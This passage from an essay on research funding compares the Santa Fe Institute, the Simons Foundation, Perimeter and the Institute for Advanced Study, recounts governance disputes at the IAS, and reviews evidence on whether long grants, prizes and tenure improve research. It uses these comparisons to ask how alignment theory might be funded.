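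The most important donor since then has been Bill Miller, a fund manager and former chair of the institute's trustees, who gave it $50 million in 2021. Santa Fe Institute's *Miller Omega Program* describes a scheme in his name for ideas that are "untested, unproven" and very uncertain, but important if right. Few funders openly ask for such proposals. The programme follows values that Miller discussed with David Krakauer, the institute's president, so Miller had a say in how it works as well as in its purpose.

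Miller also pays for visiting scholars, most of them writers, artists and philosophers. They may spend their time on any topic, and only people inside the institute can nominate them. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has an appointment until 2030. The gift's condition, according to the Santa Fe Institute, is that Miller scholars must bring perspectives that complement its scientific mission or lie outside it. This limits whom the institute may choose but leaves that person free afterwards, as does the gift of a professorship at the Institute for Advanced Study.

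American charities report their finances each year on Form 990, a public tax return. ProPublica's *Santa Fe Institute* collects the figures from the institute's returns.

| Year | Contributions ($m) | Other income ($m) | Expenses ($m) | Surplus or deficit ($m) | Net assets at end of year ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.3 | 3.1 | 12.5 | −2.2 | 48.9 |
| 2020 | 9.8 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 1.8 | 47.0 |
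| 2021 | 53.9 | 3.8 | 12.0 | 45.7 | 93.5 |
| 2022 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 15.4 | −4.0 | 83.1 |
| 2023 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 16.7 | −7.4 | 49.6 |
| 2024 | 47.3 | 4.5 | 17.0 | 34.8 | 84.4 |

Santa Fe received half of its contributions from 2013 to 2024 in two years, 2021 and 2024. In the other four years in the table, its income was $43.3 million and its expenses were $55.1 million, and it ran a deficit in three of them. Occasional very large gifts have made up the difference. Its expenses rose by 61% between 2020 and 2024, so a gift of a given size now lasts less time.

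Santa Fe's net assets (what it owns minus its debts) fell by $33.5 million in 2023, although its deficit was only $7.4 million. Share prices rose that year, so investment losses are unlikely to explain the rest. Charities count promised gifts as assets before the money arrives, so a cut in the recorded value of those promises could explain it, but the summary figures aren't detailed enough to confirm this. Santa Fe's net assets may therefore overstate the money it has on hand.

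Even if all $84.4 million were invested and available, a 5% spending rate would produce $4.2 million a year. That would cover a quarter of what the institute spent in 2024, compared with about two thirds at the Institute for Advanced Study.

Government money seems to matter less to Santa Fe than it did in 2008. Intellispect, another site that compiles tax returns, lists $2.1 million in government grants for 2022 and $6.3 million in other contributions. In 2024 the institute spent $803,341 of federal awards, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 366632*, which is less than 5% of its costs. Presumably fewer of its researchers now have to work on a federal agency's objectives. But the institute also depends more on a handful of private donors, who have not signed agreements like Perimeter's, which set fixed sums and end dates that a director can plan around.

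### Simons Investigators

The Simons Foundation supports theorists in at least three ways, on very different terms. The Simons Investigator award, for established mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists at universities, has the fewest conditions of the three. The foundation chose its first 21 Investigators in 2012. They had not known they were under consideration, and WIA Report's *Three Women Are Among the Inaugural Class of 21 Simons Investigators* (2012) described the money as having no strings attached.

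An Investigator's appointment lasts five years. Under the terms in UC Santa Cruz's *Limited Submission* (2021), the Investigator receives $100,000 a year for research and their department receives $10,000. The university gets a further 20% of these amounts for overheads, such as buildings and administration, which brings the total to $132,000 a year, or $660,000 over the five years. Each university may nominate only a limited number of candidates.

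The foundation may renew the award for another five years. Renewal depends on an evaluation of the Investigator's scientific impact, according to the University of Oxford. The foundation does not compare the work with a plan, so an Investigator could abandon the original problem in the first month and still win renewal with a good theorem about something else. The Simons Foundation's *Policies & Procedures* requires progress reports and financial statements from grantees, but these reports do not commit them to solving the problem they chose.

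All this resembles what Flexner wanted, but it goes to people who need it less than most. The Simons Foundation's *2013 Simons Investigators Awardees* describes the awards as giving outstanding scientists a stable base for long-term study. One awardee, Ngô Bảo Châu of the University of Chicago, had already proved the fundamental lemma, a deep conjecture on which a large part of number theory depended. An Investigator whose award isn't renewed still has a university post. The foundation lowers its risk by choosing people who have already succeeded and whose employers will keep paying them. Alignment theory has few people with such a record, and many of them have worked at small nonprofits, so the same rules would exclude most of the field.

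### Simons Collaborations

A Simons Collaboration is a much larger grant and looks more like an ordinary project. It pays a group of researchers up to $2 million a year for four years, including overheads, to work on one topic in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. At the end, the foundation reviews the group's scientific impact and may extend the grant by up to three years. First applications for the current competition are due by 29 October 2026, and full proposals from invited groups are due by February 2027.

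The foundation expects applicants to have a plan. Carleton University's *Simons Foundation*, a guide for applicants, says projects should have "clearly defined goals and measurable milestones". According to UC Santa Cruz's *Two Open Calls*, the foundation wants well-defined first activities and goals that let it judge the project's progress. The second version gives a group more room, because only the first steps have to be definite. Under either version, an applicant must say beforehand what progress would look like, which an Investigator never has to do.

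These milestones are less demanding than those in the strict grant imagined for Garrabrant, the main author of logical induction. The formal review comes after four years rather than six months and covers the impact of the whole collaboration. With perhaps a dozen researchers on related questions, one failed approach would not make the whole collaboration fail. But the topic must already be promising. The foundation looks for a significant new development that has opened a new area or given an old one a new direction. Garrabrant and Demski had no such development to cite in December 2013, but they did by late 2016, when a collaboration on reasoning under logical uncertainty might have fitted the rules.

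The director of a Simons collaboration must have tenure, or something equivalent, in a department that awards doctorates at an American or Canadian institution. The other lead researchers need tenured or tenure-track posts at educational institutions. Garrabrant and his colleagues would not have been eligible. As a contractor for MIRI, he would have needed a sympathetic professor to apply on his behalf.

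Professors can use a Simons collaboration grant for up to one month's extra salary in the summer, but not to teach less than is normal in their department, according to Grantable's *Simons Collaborations in Mathematics and the Physical Sciences Grant*. The foundation brings together people who already have secure jobs, and their universities still decide how much time they have for research.

### The Flatiron Institute

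The Simons Foundation itself employs the scientists at the Flatiron Institute in New York. The institute opened in 2016 and grew out of a data-analysis centre the foundation had started three years earlier. It now has five centres, for computational work in astrophysics, biology, mathematics, neuroscience and quantum physics. Leslie Greengard, who directed the first centre, wanted a place for long-term problems that needed mathematical rigour.

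Part of the reason was that universities do too little to reward software maintenance. Scientific software needs years of it, but young scientists seeking tenure and grants get more credit for new papers. Simons Foundation's *Flatiron Institute* argues that this makes long computational projects untenable in universities, and offers salaried posts as the answer. The argument applies only partly to alignment theory. Alignment theorists also do slow work that earns little academic reward, such as trying out definitions and discarding most of them. But discarded definitions, unlike working software, don't show outsiders that anyone has achieved something.

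Flatiron's research fellows have much less job security than the institute's purpose might suggest. The Simons Foundation's *Flatiron Research Fellow Opportunities*, a call for astrophysicists to start in autumn 2027, offers two years at $95,000 a year, with a third year "contingent on continued performance". Fellows direct their own research, have a budget for travel and visitors, and do not have to apply for grants. The foundation does not require them to solve a particular problem, but it selects them partly for how well their proposals fit the work of existing staff. It also expects them to share what they learn through papers, talks or software.

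Garrabrant's work on logical induction gives some idea of how a fellow with a hard theoretical problem might fare. If Garrabrant had begun such a fellowship in June 2013, the decision about a third year would have come by June 2015. The only solid result by then was an algorithm from March 2015 that its inventor called "hacky", and the central idea was still eight months away. A patient director might well have granted the third year, in which case the fellowship would have ended in June 2016, after the discovery but before the paper. Three years would have been just about enough, but only if a reviewer had seen promise in the early algorithm.

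### The Simons Foundation since 2024

Jim Simons died in May 2024, but the founders had already planned for new leadership. In *Announcing the Launch of Simons Foundation 2.0*, Simons and Simons (2021) said that they would both give up daily management that July and that the astronomer David Spergel would become president. That year, Marilyn Simons told Inside Philanthropy that the couple imagined the foundation "carrying on in perpetuity" (*The Simons Foundation Has a New President for the First Time*).

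When Simons died, the Simons Foundation (2024) quoted Spergel to the same effect. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Jim Simons (1938-2024)* that he had also heard there would be no operational changes. The foundation's actions so far fit these statements. In August 2025 it announced three new Collaborations, on black holes, quantum field theory, and the physics of learning and neural computation. The last is about how brains and artificial networks learn, so the foundation is willing to fund theory close to AI when established scientists propose it.

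The foundation has also added a programme, in memory of its co-founder, that supports doctoral students in mathematics during their fourth and fifth years. It provides $30,000 for each student's research over the two years, $2,000 for the department and $6,400 for overheads (Simons Foundation, *Second Class of Simons Dissertation Fellows in Mathematics Announced*, 2026). In its 2024 annual report, the Simons Foundation (2025) noted growing pressure to narrow American government funding to a few commercially or militarily useful fields, such as AI, and said it would keep supporting a much broader range of basic science.

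The Simons Foundation's plan to last for ever commits it to keeping its endowment, but not to any particular programme. Spergel and the board could end the Investigator awards or close a Flatiron centre without breaking that commitment. Theorists who depend on the foundation have good reason to expect it to exist in 30 years, but they can be less sure that it will still fund their subject.

### Who depends most on renewal

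The four organisations differ in how much of their costs they must cover with funding that outsiders have to renew. Perimeter depends on renewal the most. In the eight months to March 2025, its government support, donations and research grants equalled about 90% of its operating costs. If an agreement lapsed, it could draw more heavily on its endowment, but only for a time.

Santa Fe comes second by a small margin. By the generous estimate above, its assets could support a quarter of its 2024 budget, leaving 75% to raise. At the end of 2023, before the following year's large contributions, the same calculation would have left 85%. Perimeter's income is also easier to predict, because the governments that fund it commit for three to five years at a time. A director who feared sudden cuts more than slow negotiations might prefer Perimeter's position.

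The Institute for Advanced Study is third, since only about a third of its annual costs must come from sources other than its endowment. The Simons Foundation depends on renewal least because it spends the Simons family's endowment and has no outside funder to satisfy. It is also one of the outside donors that Perimeter and the Institute for Advanced Study depend on.

The four institutions rank very differently on researchers' job security than on the security of their own income. Perimeter has the least secure income, yet its tenured physicists can expect to keep their posts until they retire, as can the permanent faculty in Princeton. Santa Fe's professors face a decision about their posts every five years. The Simons Foundation has the most secure money but gives much of it out for short periods: five years to an Investigator, four to a Collaboration and two to a Flatiron fellow. A large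 endowment allows an organisation to offer long appointments, but its leaders may prefer shorter ones so that they can change their minds.

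## Who decides what is worth doing when there are no milestones?

Someone has to choose who gets a post, whether it lasts two years or forty. Funders who give up milestones have no plan to judge, so they have to judge the researcher instead. Specialists are usually the best people to do this, and many of them already work at the institute or are close to someone who does, so removing milestones shifts the judgement from funders to insiders.

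The trustees of the Institute for Advanced Study argued about this in 1936. The School of Mathematics was spending $30,000 a year on stipends for members. Lewis Weed, a trustee from Johns Hopkins University, thought the money would be better spent on two professors, and wanted the trustees to approve each recipient. According to Beatrice Stern's *A History of the Institute for Advanced Study, 1930-1950*, which the Institute commissioned, Flexner defended the stipends and flatly denied that trustees were competent to choose among mathematicians.

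### Four ways of choosing people

A director can act quickly, and can hire in a subject that nobody at the institute works on yet. Flexner recruited the Institute's first professors this way. The Flatiron Institute comes closest to this model today, because each of its centres has a director who shapes the staff. The usual error is favouritism, because directors know a limited number of people, and the friends of someone they trust will look safer than strangers.

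At the Institute for Advanced Study, the permanent faculty choose the members and vote on new professors. Faculty with this power can recognize good work in their own subjects, but they tend to elect people like themselves. In 1965 a committee of trustees found that the Institute's range had become much narrower than Flexner intended. It had schools of mathematics, natural sciences and historical studies, the last of which leaned towards the classical and medieval worlds, and it no longer had a school of economics and politics. Carl Kaysen, who became director the next year, attributed the narrowing to "various reasons", so this tendency to elect similar people may be only part of the explanation.

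Perimeter relies more on its committee of outside scientists. Outside reviewers have less reason to protect a colleague or a favourite subject, but they tend to be cautious. A reviewer who backs a strange idea may look foolish if it fails, while few people hear about the good ideas a reviewer turns down. Reviewers short of time also fall back on publications and citations, which Perimeter already counts for its government funders.

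All four organisations put time limits on junior posts, and Santa Fe puts them on its professors too. If an appointment turns out to be a mistake, the contract can run out without anyone having to declare the researcher a failure. But time limits also create pressure to publish, so a fellow with two years at Flatiron has good reason to pick a problem that will produce a paper in one. Even so, on a tour of Europe in 1938, Flexner decided that he preferred what he took to be the English system, in which scholars held posts for five or seven years and could expect an extension if they produced good work. He noted that he had been on yearly appointments for thirty years.

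Most institutes combine several of these methods. Who has the final say matters mainly when people disagree, as it has at least twice at the Institute for Advanced Study.

### Flexner and the economists, 1938 to 1939

In 1938 Flexner held most of the power over appointments. He proposed each new professor and their salary, and the trustees voted. He still needed the founders, Louis Bamberger and Caroline Bamberger Fuld, to agree to pay for anything large. A few professors sat on the board, but their colleagues had not elected them, and the faculty as a whole had no vote and hardly ever met. The School of Mathematics had more independence than the other schools. It had chosen its own short-term members since 1933, according to the *Beatrice Stern research files*.

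Flexner wanted to strengthen the School of Economics and Politics, which had three professors: the economist Winfield Riefler, the historian Edward Earle and the political scientist David Mitrany. For years he had hoped to hire Walter Stewart, who had taught Riefler and then employed him at the Federal Reserve. Stewart wanted the Institute to hire Robert Warren, his friend and associate of sixteen years, on the same terms. Riefler had planned a tightly organised group to study finance, but in July 1938 he told Flexner that he had failed to convince Stewart and would stop pressing the plan. He even suggested hiring another of Stewart's friends, because Stewart talked economics more freely with that friend than with anyone else.

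That October the trustees appointed Stewart and Warren at $15,000 each, the highest salary the Institute paid. Flexner assured them the money would be available. He had kept the plan from Earle and Mitrany, who would soon be the new men's colleagues.

The money did not arrive, as Bamberger held back and the Rockefeller Foundation refused a request for $25,000 a year. The trustees cut the mathematicians' stipends for the following year from $30,000 to $17,500 and passed a budget with a deficit of $43,000. The archaeologist Hetty Goldman, who had accepted a small honorarium on the understanding that a proper salary would follow when the Institute could afford one, pointed out to Flexner that it had just found the money for two economists.

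In January 1939 Flexner told the trustees that each school should run its own affairs without general rules, and that the director should have the final say on appointing professors after taking advice inside and outside the Institute. He feared that regular faculty meetings would annoy the most productive scholars and give more influence to "those who were intellectually less important". His concern had some basis, because committees take time and the people who enjoy them are not always the best researchers. But Flexner also told the trustees that a school's own members were normally the best judges of a candidate, yet he had not consulted two of the three professors in Economics and Politics.

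The professors asked for rather little. On 15 March, Einstein, Goldman and the mathematician Marston Morse wrote to Flexner on behalf of their colleagues. All the professors wanted the trustees to consult the faculty before choosing a future director, and a majority wanted the same before the appointment of any professor. They accepted that the director and trustees would still decide, and asked Flexner to pass on their views. In May he told the trustees only that the professors had repeated his own opinion that the faculty should be consulted on the rare occasions when a matter of general interest came up. He added that professors were the trustees' natural advisers, but that no formal rule should limit the trustees' freedom to decide. The trustees reappointed him for another year.

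Earle and Einstein then went to two of the trustees, who told Flexner in early June that he should retire. Earle followed with a letter that Oswald Veblen, the senior mathematician, had helped him draft. In it Earle complained of the way Flexner had appointed the economists, his refusal to pass on the faculty's request, and his favouritism, from which Earle admitted he had probably benefited. Flexner eventually replied that Earle's job was to advance scholarship and that nobody expected him to be the Institute's architect. By then Flexner had given in. He told the trustees during the summer that he would go, and resigned on 9 October. The public explanation was a doctor's advice, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Dr. Abraham Flexner Lauded for Services to Higher Education*.

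Besides appointments, the two sides had fought over office space, pensions, and whether Flexner was ignoring anti-Semitism at Princeton University. Stern blames much of the quarrel on Veblen's ambition. According to her, he told colleagues that Flexner had presented the economists to the trustees as temporary and then recorded them as permanent, a claim they could not check. She also reports that Veblen had welcomed the appointments at the October meeting. A later article from the Institute for Advanced Study, *The Forgotten Director?*, puts more emphasis on Flexner's authoritarian style. Nobody counted votes, but Earle guessed that 11 or 12 of the 16 professors would have declared no confidence in Flexner.

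Earle had wanted a joint committee of trustees and professors to choose directors, and had wanted new professors appointed only if the whole faculty nominated them, but he got neither. Bamberger named Frank Aydelotte, the president of Swarthmore College and one of the trustees, as his choice for director, and the chair of the board interviewed the professors two days before the vote. Aydelotte nevertheless changed how the Institute worked by calling regular faculty meetings, taking advice from a committee of three professors and setting up a procedure for appointing new professors. Stern records that in the 1940s Aydelotte said even permanent posts below the rank of professor would first need the approval of the faculty concerned.

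### Kaysen and Bellah, 1973

Kaysen wrote in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Report of the Director, 1966-1976* that Aydelotte's procedure had broken down by the time he arrived in 1966. The trustees had hired Kaysen, an economist from Harvard, to widen the Institute's range, especially by adding work on the problems of contemporary society. He decided that this required a new school of social science. He started the programme with four visiting members in 1968, and the Ford Foundation offered him $1.5 million on condition that he raise another $2 million elsewhere. In 1970 the anthropologist Clifford Geertz became the programme's first professor.

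In 1972 Kaysen and Geertz nominated Robert Bellah, a sociologist of religion from Berkeley who was a member of the Institute that year. The faculty voted on nominations, but the trustees made the appointment. The director had to represent the faculty's views fairly to the trustees and also advise them on whether the candidate was good enough and the field important enough. These rules worked as long as the director and the faculty agreed.

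On 15 January 1973 the faculty rejected Bellah by 13 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions. All the mathematicians and half the historians voted against him, and all the physicists voted for him, according to Oaklawn Library Friends' biographical page *Robert N. Bellah*. Schumer's Harvard Crimson news story, *Kaysen Cancels Kennedy School Godkin Series*, gave the count as 14 to 6 and called the post a one-year appointment, but Kaysen's own report shows that it was a professorship. After the vote Kaysen announced that he would recommend Bellah to the trustees anyway.

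Bellah's opponents objected to both the candidate and the director. TIME's *Education* reported mutterings about "second-rate scholarship" and "breach of confidence". Princeton Comment, a local blog, quotes a New York Times obituary in which Bellah's colleagues suggested that scientists had not thought religion a rigorous enough subject to study. The majority had a strong case on procedure, because a vote on academic quality seems to serve little purpose if the director may override a clear result.

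The argument on Kaysen's side is that Geertz was the only professor the Institute had hired for the new programme. If a majority of the faculty could block any appointment, the established subjects would have a veto over every new subject, and the trustees could never have carried out their decision to broaden the Institute. The vote is poor evidence about Bellah's quality in either direction. Mathematicians are not obvious judges of a sociologist, but the physicists who supported Bellah were no better qualified, and the historians, whose work was closest to his, were evenly split.

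The trustees sided with Kaysen and appointed Bellah, but he withdrew after his eldest daughter died in April 1973. He stayed at Berkeley and later co-wrote *Habits of the Heart* (1985), a widely read study of American individualism. The book's success is some evidence for Kaysen's judgement, though it probably would not have persuaded someone who thought the whole subject lacked rigour.

On 27 April the trustees issued a memo with the Dilworth report on the conflict, named after the board's chair, J. Richardson Dilworth, according to a record at the Institute for Advanced Study. The trustees and faculty also set up a joint committee on governance. In *Institute for Advanced Study Board of Trustees Governance Committee materials*, Milnor and Adler (1973) proposed how to decide appointments. John Milnor, a mathematician, and Stephen Adler, a physicist, came from the two schools that had voted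 in opposite ways. By the next year the argument had moved from Bellah to the director's powers, and the committee's chair, Petersen (1974), wrote to its faculty members about a document on how to choose a director, for what term and with what duties.

Kaysen's school survived the loss of his candidate. The trustees gave it formal status in 1973, the economist Albert Hirschman joined it the next year, and it is still one of the Institute's four schools. Kaysen stepped down in 1976.

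Another of Kaysen's programmes caused much less trouble. From 1969 to 1976, about 20 members studied how people and organisations use information to make decisions. Two psychologists led it on long but temporary appointments, and outside grants paid for most of the members. Kaysen thought the programme was a success and wanted it to continue, but it ended when the money did. Because the appointments were temporary, the Institute was not left with a professor in the subject to support until retirement. A director who gambles on a new field does less harm and alarms the faculty less by starting with temporary posts.

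### The founding subjects at Perimeter

At Perimeter, discretion shaped the whole institute. Howard Burton had a doctorate in physics but no great reputation as a researcher when Mike Lazaridis hired him to set it up. They built it around foundational questions, such as how to reconcile gravity with quantum theory and what quantum theory implies about reality. Most jobs in quantum gravity went to string theorists, and few physics departments hired people to study what quantum theory implies about reality. Perimeter hired string theorists, but also people working on rival approaches. One of its earliest faculty members was Lee Smolin, a leading figure in loop quantum gravity, which treats space as made of tiny discrete pieces.

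An ordinary physics faculty would probably not have voted for this mixture, and some of the results have been good. Robert Spekkens, as a young researcher at Perimeter, invented a toy theory in which an observer can never know more than half of what there is to know about a system. This restriction reproduces a surprising number of effects that physicists had thought peculiar to quantum theory. The effects it doesn't reproduce need some other explanation. Specialists still build on the theory. The outside review that helped Burton win federal money in 2006 was also very favourable.

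However, no experiment has yet confirmed either loop quantum gravity or string theory, so nobody can say whether Perimeter backed a correct theory. A favourable review shows that the researchers were good, which is easier to establish than whether they chose the right subject. After Burton left in 2007, his successor, the cosmologist Neil Turok, kept the institute's original subjects but added areas such as condensed-matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, where theorists can more often check their ideas against experiments.

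I think Burton and Lazaridis made a reasonable bet, partly because many physicists could at least check the mathematics. The founder of an alignment institute would be making a similar bet with fewer people able to check the work.

### Conditions for trusting a director

The strongest argument for director discretion is that a new institute has no faculty to vote, and a new subject has no supporters among the existing faculty. The best evidence for it is Flexner's early appointments, which included Einstein and John von Neumann, though Nazi persecution made these easier by driving some of Europe's best scholars to look for work just as he was hiring. Kaysen himself attributed the Institute's instant success to this "tragic turn of history". Flexner later used the same freedom to let Stewart bring in a friend.

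The difference may lie partly in whom Flexner was judging and for whom. When Aydelotte succeeded him, Flexner wrote that the new director had the great advantage of being a scholar, and added, "I, alas, have never been a scholar." Specialists will put up with a decision they dislike if they respect the judgement behind it. Flexner had told Weed that trustees could not choose among mathematicians, and his professors could fairly have raised a similar objection to Flexner, an educational reformer, choosing economists.

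Kaysen found that having a good scholar in charge isn't enough. He had been a professor of political economy at Harvard, but mathematicians had no special reason to defer to him on a sociologist's merits. He needed an outside verdict that both sides had agreed beforehand to respect. A panel of eminent sociologists might have supplied one in 1973. Such a verdict is harder to arrange in alignment theory, which has few agreed standards, as Open Philanthropy's difficulties in judging MIRI suggest.

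There also has to be a way to remove the director. In 1939 the trustees could have declined to renew Flexner's annual appointment. They renewed it in May because he controlled what they heard about the faculty, and reversing that decision took private visits, a summer of letters and a good deal of gossip. A fixed term of about five years, with a review in which trustees and outside specialists speak to the researchers without the director present, would have brought the complaints out sooner. If removal were much easier than that, a determined faction could get rid of any director who hired outside its subject. If Stern is right about Veblen, one such faction managed this without a vote.

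## Does long, unconditional funding produce better research?

An institute may choose its researchers well and still not improve their work. Flexner was sure that freedom would improve it, but his essay cited only successes. Economists have since worked out when patience benefits a funder, and several have measured what happens to scientists who receive longer grants, famous prizes or jobs for life.

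### When patience pays

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a funder who can see a researcher's results but not how the researcher spends their time. The work lasts two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the researcher can repeat a familiar method, try a new idea, or do very little.

Suppose the familiar method produces a result half the time. The new idea has an even chance of being sound. If it is sound, it produces a result 80% of the time, and if it isn't, it never does. The first attempt at the new idea therefore has a 40% chance of success, compared with 50% for the familiar method. But one success shows that the idea is sound, and the researcher can then keep using it with an 80% chance of a result each time. After a first failure, the chance that the idea is sound drops to one in six, so the researcher does better to return to the familiar method.

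A researcher who tries the new idea once, and returns to the familiar method if it fails, can expect 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02 results over two periods, compared with 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from using the familiar method twice. In general, if the familiar method succeeds with probability p, and the new one with probability q once it has succeeded before, the first attempt is worth making when its chance of success is at least p/(1 + q − p). Here that threshold is about 38%, just below the new idea's 40%. More time helps a great deal, because the researcher can use a good idea for longer. Over ten periods, the same strategy yields about six expected results, compared with five from the familiar method.

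Whether the researcher tries the idea depends on how the funder pays. The table gives the researcher's expected pay under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Familiar method | New idea | No work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 per result, second period guaranteed | $100 | $102 | $0 |
| $100 per result, dismissal after an early failure | $75 | $72 | $0 |
| $100 for a result in the second period only, second period guaranteed | $50 | $62 | $0 |
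| Fixed salary of $100 in total | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Trying a new idea is worthwhile because a researcher whose idea fails can return to the familiar method. A strict milestone grant removes this fallback by threatening dismissal, which makes the familiar method the better choice from the start. Paying only for late results instead raises the advantage of the new idea from $2 to $12, which could compensate a researcher for the extra effort of learning something unfamiliar.

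Manso proves a more general version of this. The best contract for encouraging new ideas pays nothing for an early success by itself, and it pays more for a failure followed by a success than for a success followed by a failure. In Manso's illustration, the first attempt succeeds only 30% of the time, so an early failure is better evidence that the researcher tried something new than two successes would be. The best contract may even pay for that failure. A funder would accept these odds only if a discovery kept its value beyond the two periods, for example because other researchers could use it.

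Manso also shows that a series of short contracts cannot do as well as one long contract, because a funder with a long contract can put off paying until the second period, when it knows more about what the researcher did in the first. This supports committing money in advance, which an endowment makes easier.

But the model supports long funding, not unconditional funding. A permanent professorship is closest to the fixed salary in the table, which gives no financial reason either to avoid a new idea or to work on one, so it relies on curiosity and reputation. Manso recommends patience together with a reward for late success. In a laboratory experiment by Manso and a colleague, participants explored more under that combination than under a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay.

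Job security is also less useful for people who already prefer new ideas to routine work. In Manso's model, the main risk with such people is that they work too little, which the threat of dismissal can help prevent. Many alignment theorists probably chose the field because they like strange questions, so they may need less encouragement to explore than a biologist with a productive laboratory.

Finally, the researcher has to find out whether the first attempt failed. A mathematician may come across a counterexample to a false conjecture, but an alignment theorist may never learn that their definition of "goal" is poor. A longer contract would then only fund more years of work based on that definition.

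### Biologists with longer grants

In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for a grant covering three projects. The reviewers liked two and told him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third anyway, and within four years he had strong evidence that the method worked. He shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. He later said that the NIH would have ended his funding if the data had come too late.

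Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* to introduce a comparison between the NIH and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private charity. A standard NIH grant pays for a specified project and typically comes up for renewal after three to five years. Hughes usually appoints a biologist for five years and lets that person change direction at will. If it does not renew the appointment, it keeps paying for another two years while the scientist looks for other funding.

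The study compares 73 biologists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed NIH grants to run their laboratories. Azoulay and colleagues removed anyone without a close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 Hughes investigators and 348 prize-winners. They gave more weight to prize-winners whose earlier records looked like those of Hughes investigators, and then compared how much each group's output changed.

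Appointment by Hughes raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, the number among the most cited 5% in the life sciences by 55%, and the number in the top 1% by 97%. Hughes investigators also had more failures, publishing about 35% more papers that were cited less than any they had written before their appointment. Their papers dealt with newer topics and had less in common with their earlier work.

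Azoulay and colleagues put particular weight on the failures, because if Hughes had merely picked rising stars, one would expect more successes but not more failures. NIH reviewers also gave Hughes investigators' grant applications worse scores than the comparison group's, even though the Hughes investigators were producing more highly cited work.

The two groups' output was much the same for about three years after the appointments, and the Hughes investigators pulled ahead only in the fourth or fifth year. A funder that reviewed the programme after three years would have concluded that it made no difference.

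There are good reasons to doubt that the longer appointment caused the whole effect. Before appointment, Hughes investigators had published an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize-winners. Weighting reduces that gap, but the selection panel may also have picked people it could tell were about to try something new. Hughes investigators also had larger budgets, and published no more papers per dollar. They received detailed criticism from eminent scientists and may have attracted better students. The study cannot separate the effect of a longer appointment from the effects of these other advantages.

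The funding was also conditional. Hughes stopped funding about 15% of the investigators after their first term and 28% of those who remained after their second. A scientist's recent output had no detectable effect on the decision at the first review but a large effect at the second. This arrangement is close to what Manso recommends, and it is more like a Simons Investigator award than a permanent chair at the Institute for Advanced Study.

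The European Research Council funds individual scientists for up to five years. A 2022 study by Veugelers and colleagues, summarised in *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), compared its grantees with unsuccessful applicants. Winning a grant made early-career researchers more likely to take up risky work, but had no such effect on established ones. The Council's reviewers were also less likely to fund researchers who did risky work. Long grants may therefore do more for early-career researchers than for established ones, provided that selection panels don't reject those who take risks.

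### Mathematicians after the Fields Medal

Alignment theory looks more like mathematics than laboratory biology, and the most detailed study of leading mathematicians is less encouraging. The Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, goes every four years to between two and four people under 40. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) compared 47 medallists with 43 "contenders", who had won other major prizes and produced heavily cited early work.

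Luck had a lot to do with who won. Oded Schramm, for example, missed the age limit for the 2002 medals by three weeks. Before the medal, the medallists and the contenders both published three to four papers a year. A decade or two afterwards, the medallists published about 1.5 fewer a year than the contenders. After allowing for age and differences between individuals, Borjas and Doran estimated the fall at 24%.

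The medallists' later papers also attracted fewer citations on average. Their chance of ranking in the top 0.5% of mathematicians by average citations per paper in a given year fell by 15.6 percentage points relative to the contenders. They trained slightly fewer students as well.

Medallists' output fell partly because they worked in unfamiliar fields more often. Before the medal, roughly 5% of each group's papers were in fields far from their usual ones. Afterwards the share rose to 10% for contenders and 25% for medallists. A paper in an unfamiliar field took about 0.2 years longer to write, and Borjas and Doran estimate that this accounts for half the fall in output. They cannot say how much of the other half is due to leisure and how much to the invitations and duties that come with fame.

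Some of these changes of field were very valuable. After winning a medal for work on the shapes of high-dimensional spaces, Stephen Smale began studying oscillators, which physicists regarded as elementary, and laid the mathematical foundations of chaos theory. The study's citation counts come from a limited set of journals, most of them mathematical, so they may miss the influence of medallists who moved into biology or economics.

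Winning a medal differs from receiving a long grant. The medallists gained fame and better offers, but most of the contenders presumably had secure university posts too. The contenders' output hardly changed after they became too old to win, so security alone does not seem to make excellent mathematicians stop. Some contenders were on the list because of prizes for lifetime achievement, which favour people who keep working, but Borjas and Doran found much the same contrast between medallists and contenders when they left out the winners of those prizes.

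### Professors after tenure

Tenure is the closest most academics come to unconditional funding of their time. In *Tenure and research trajectories*, published in the science journal *PNAS*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) followed more than 12,000 American academics in 15 disciplines from five years before they received tenure to five years after.

The average academic published more each year until just before tenure. Output then stayed close to its peak in laboratory subjects such as biology and chemistry, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. Very few people stopped publishing after tenure, and many published more than before. Tripodi told Physics World that teams and steady funding may keep laboratories productive, whereas people in subjects like mathematics depend more on their own efforts.

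Papers also became less influential after tenure. Tripodi and colleagues count a paper as a hit if it is among the most cited 5% in its subfield and year. The number of hits and their share of all papers both fell, in laboratory and non-laboratory subjects. Researchers' most cited papers tended to come before tenure, whereas in comparison groups outside the tenure system they could come at any point.

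Meanwhile, the share of novel papers rose. The study counts a paper as novel if its references combine journals that other papers seldom cite together. About two thirds of professors took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and almost all of them also continued with an old one.

More novelty with fewer hits would make sense if security encourages people to take risks, but other explanations also fit. Universities give tenure to people who have just done well, and some of them will have been on an unusually good run that was bound to end. The rise in novelty had no sharp break at the date of tenure, so it may have come with age. Tripodi and colleagues say that their evidence on novelty shows only a correlation. They also stop after five years, a short time to judge a risky idea in mathematics, and leave out philosophers, whose work is in some ways the closest to conceptual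 alignment research.

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new work falls steeply as researchers move further from their previous work. This may help explain the medallists' lower citations. Yet among professors who started a new topic after tenure, papers on the new topic did better than their later papers on the old one. Both findings could be true if most of these professors moved only a short distance, or if those who published on a new topic were the ones who had chosen it well.

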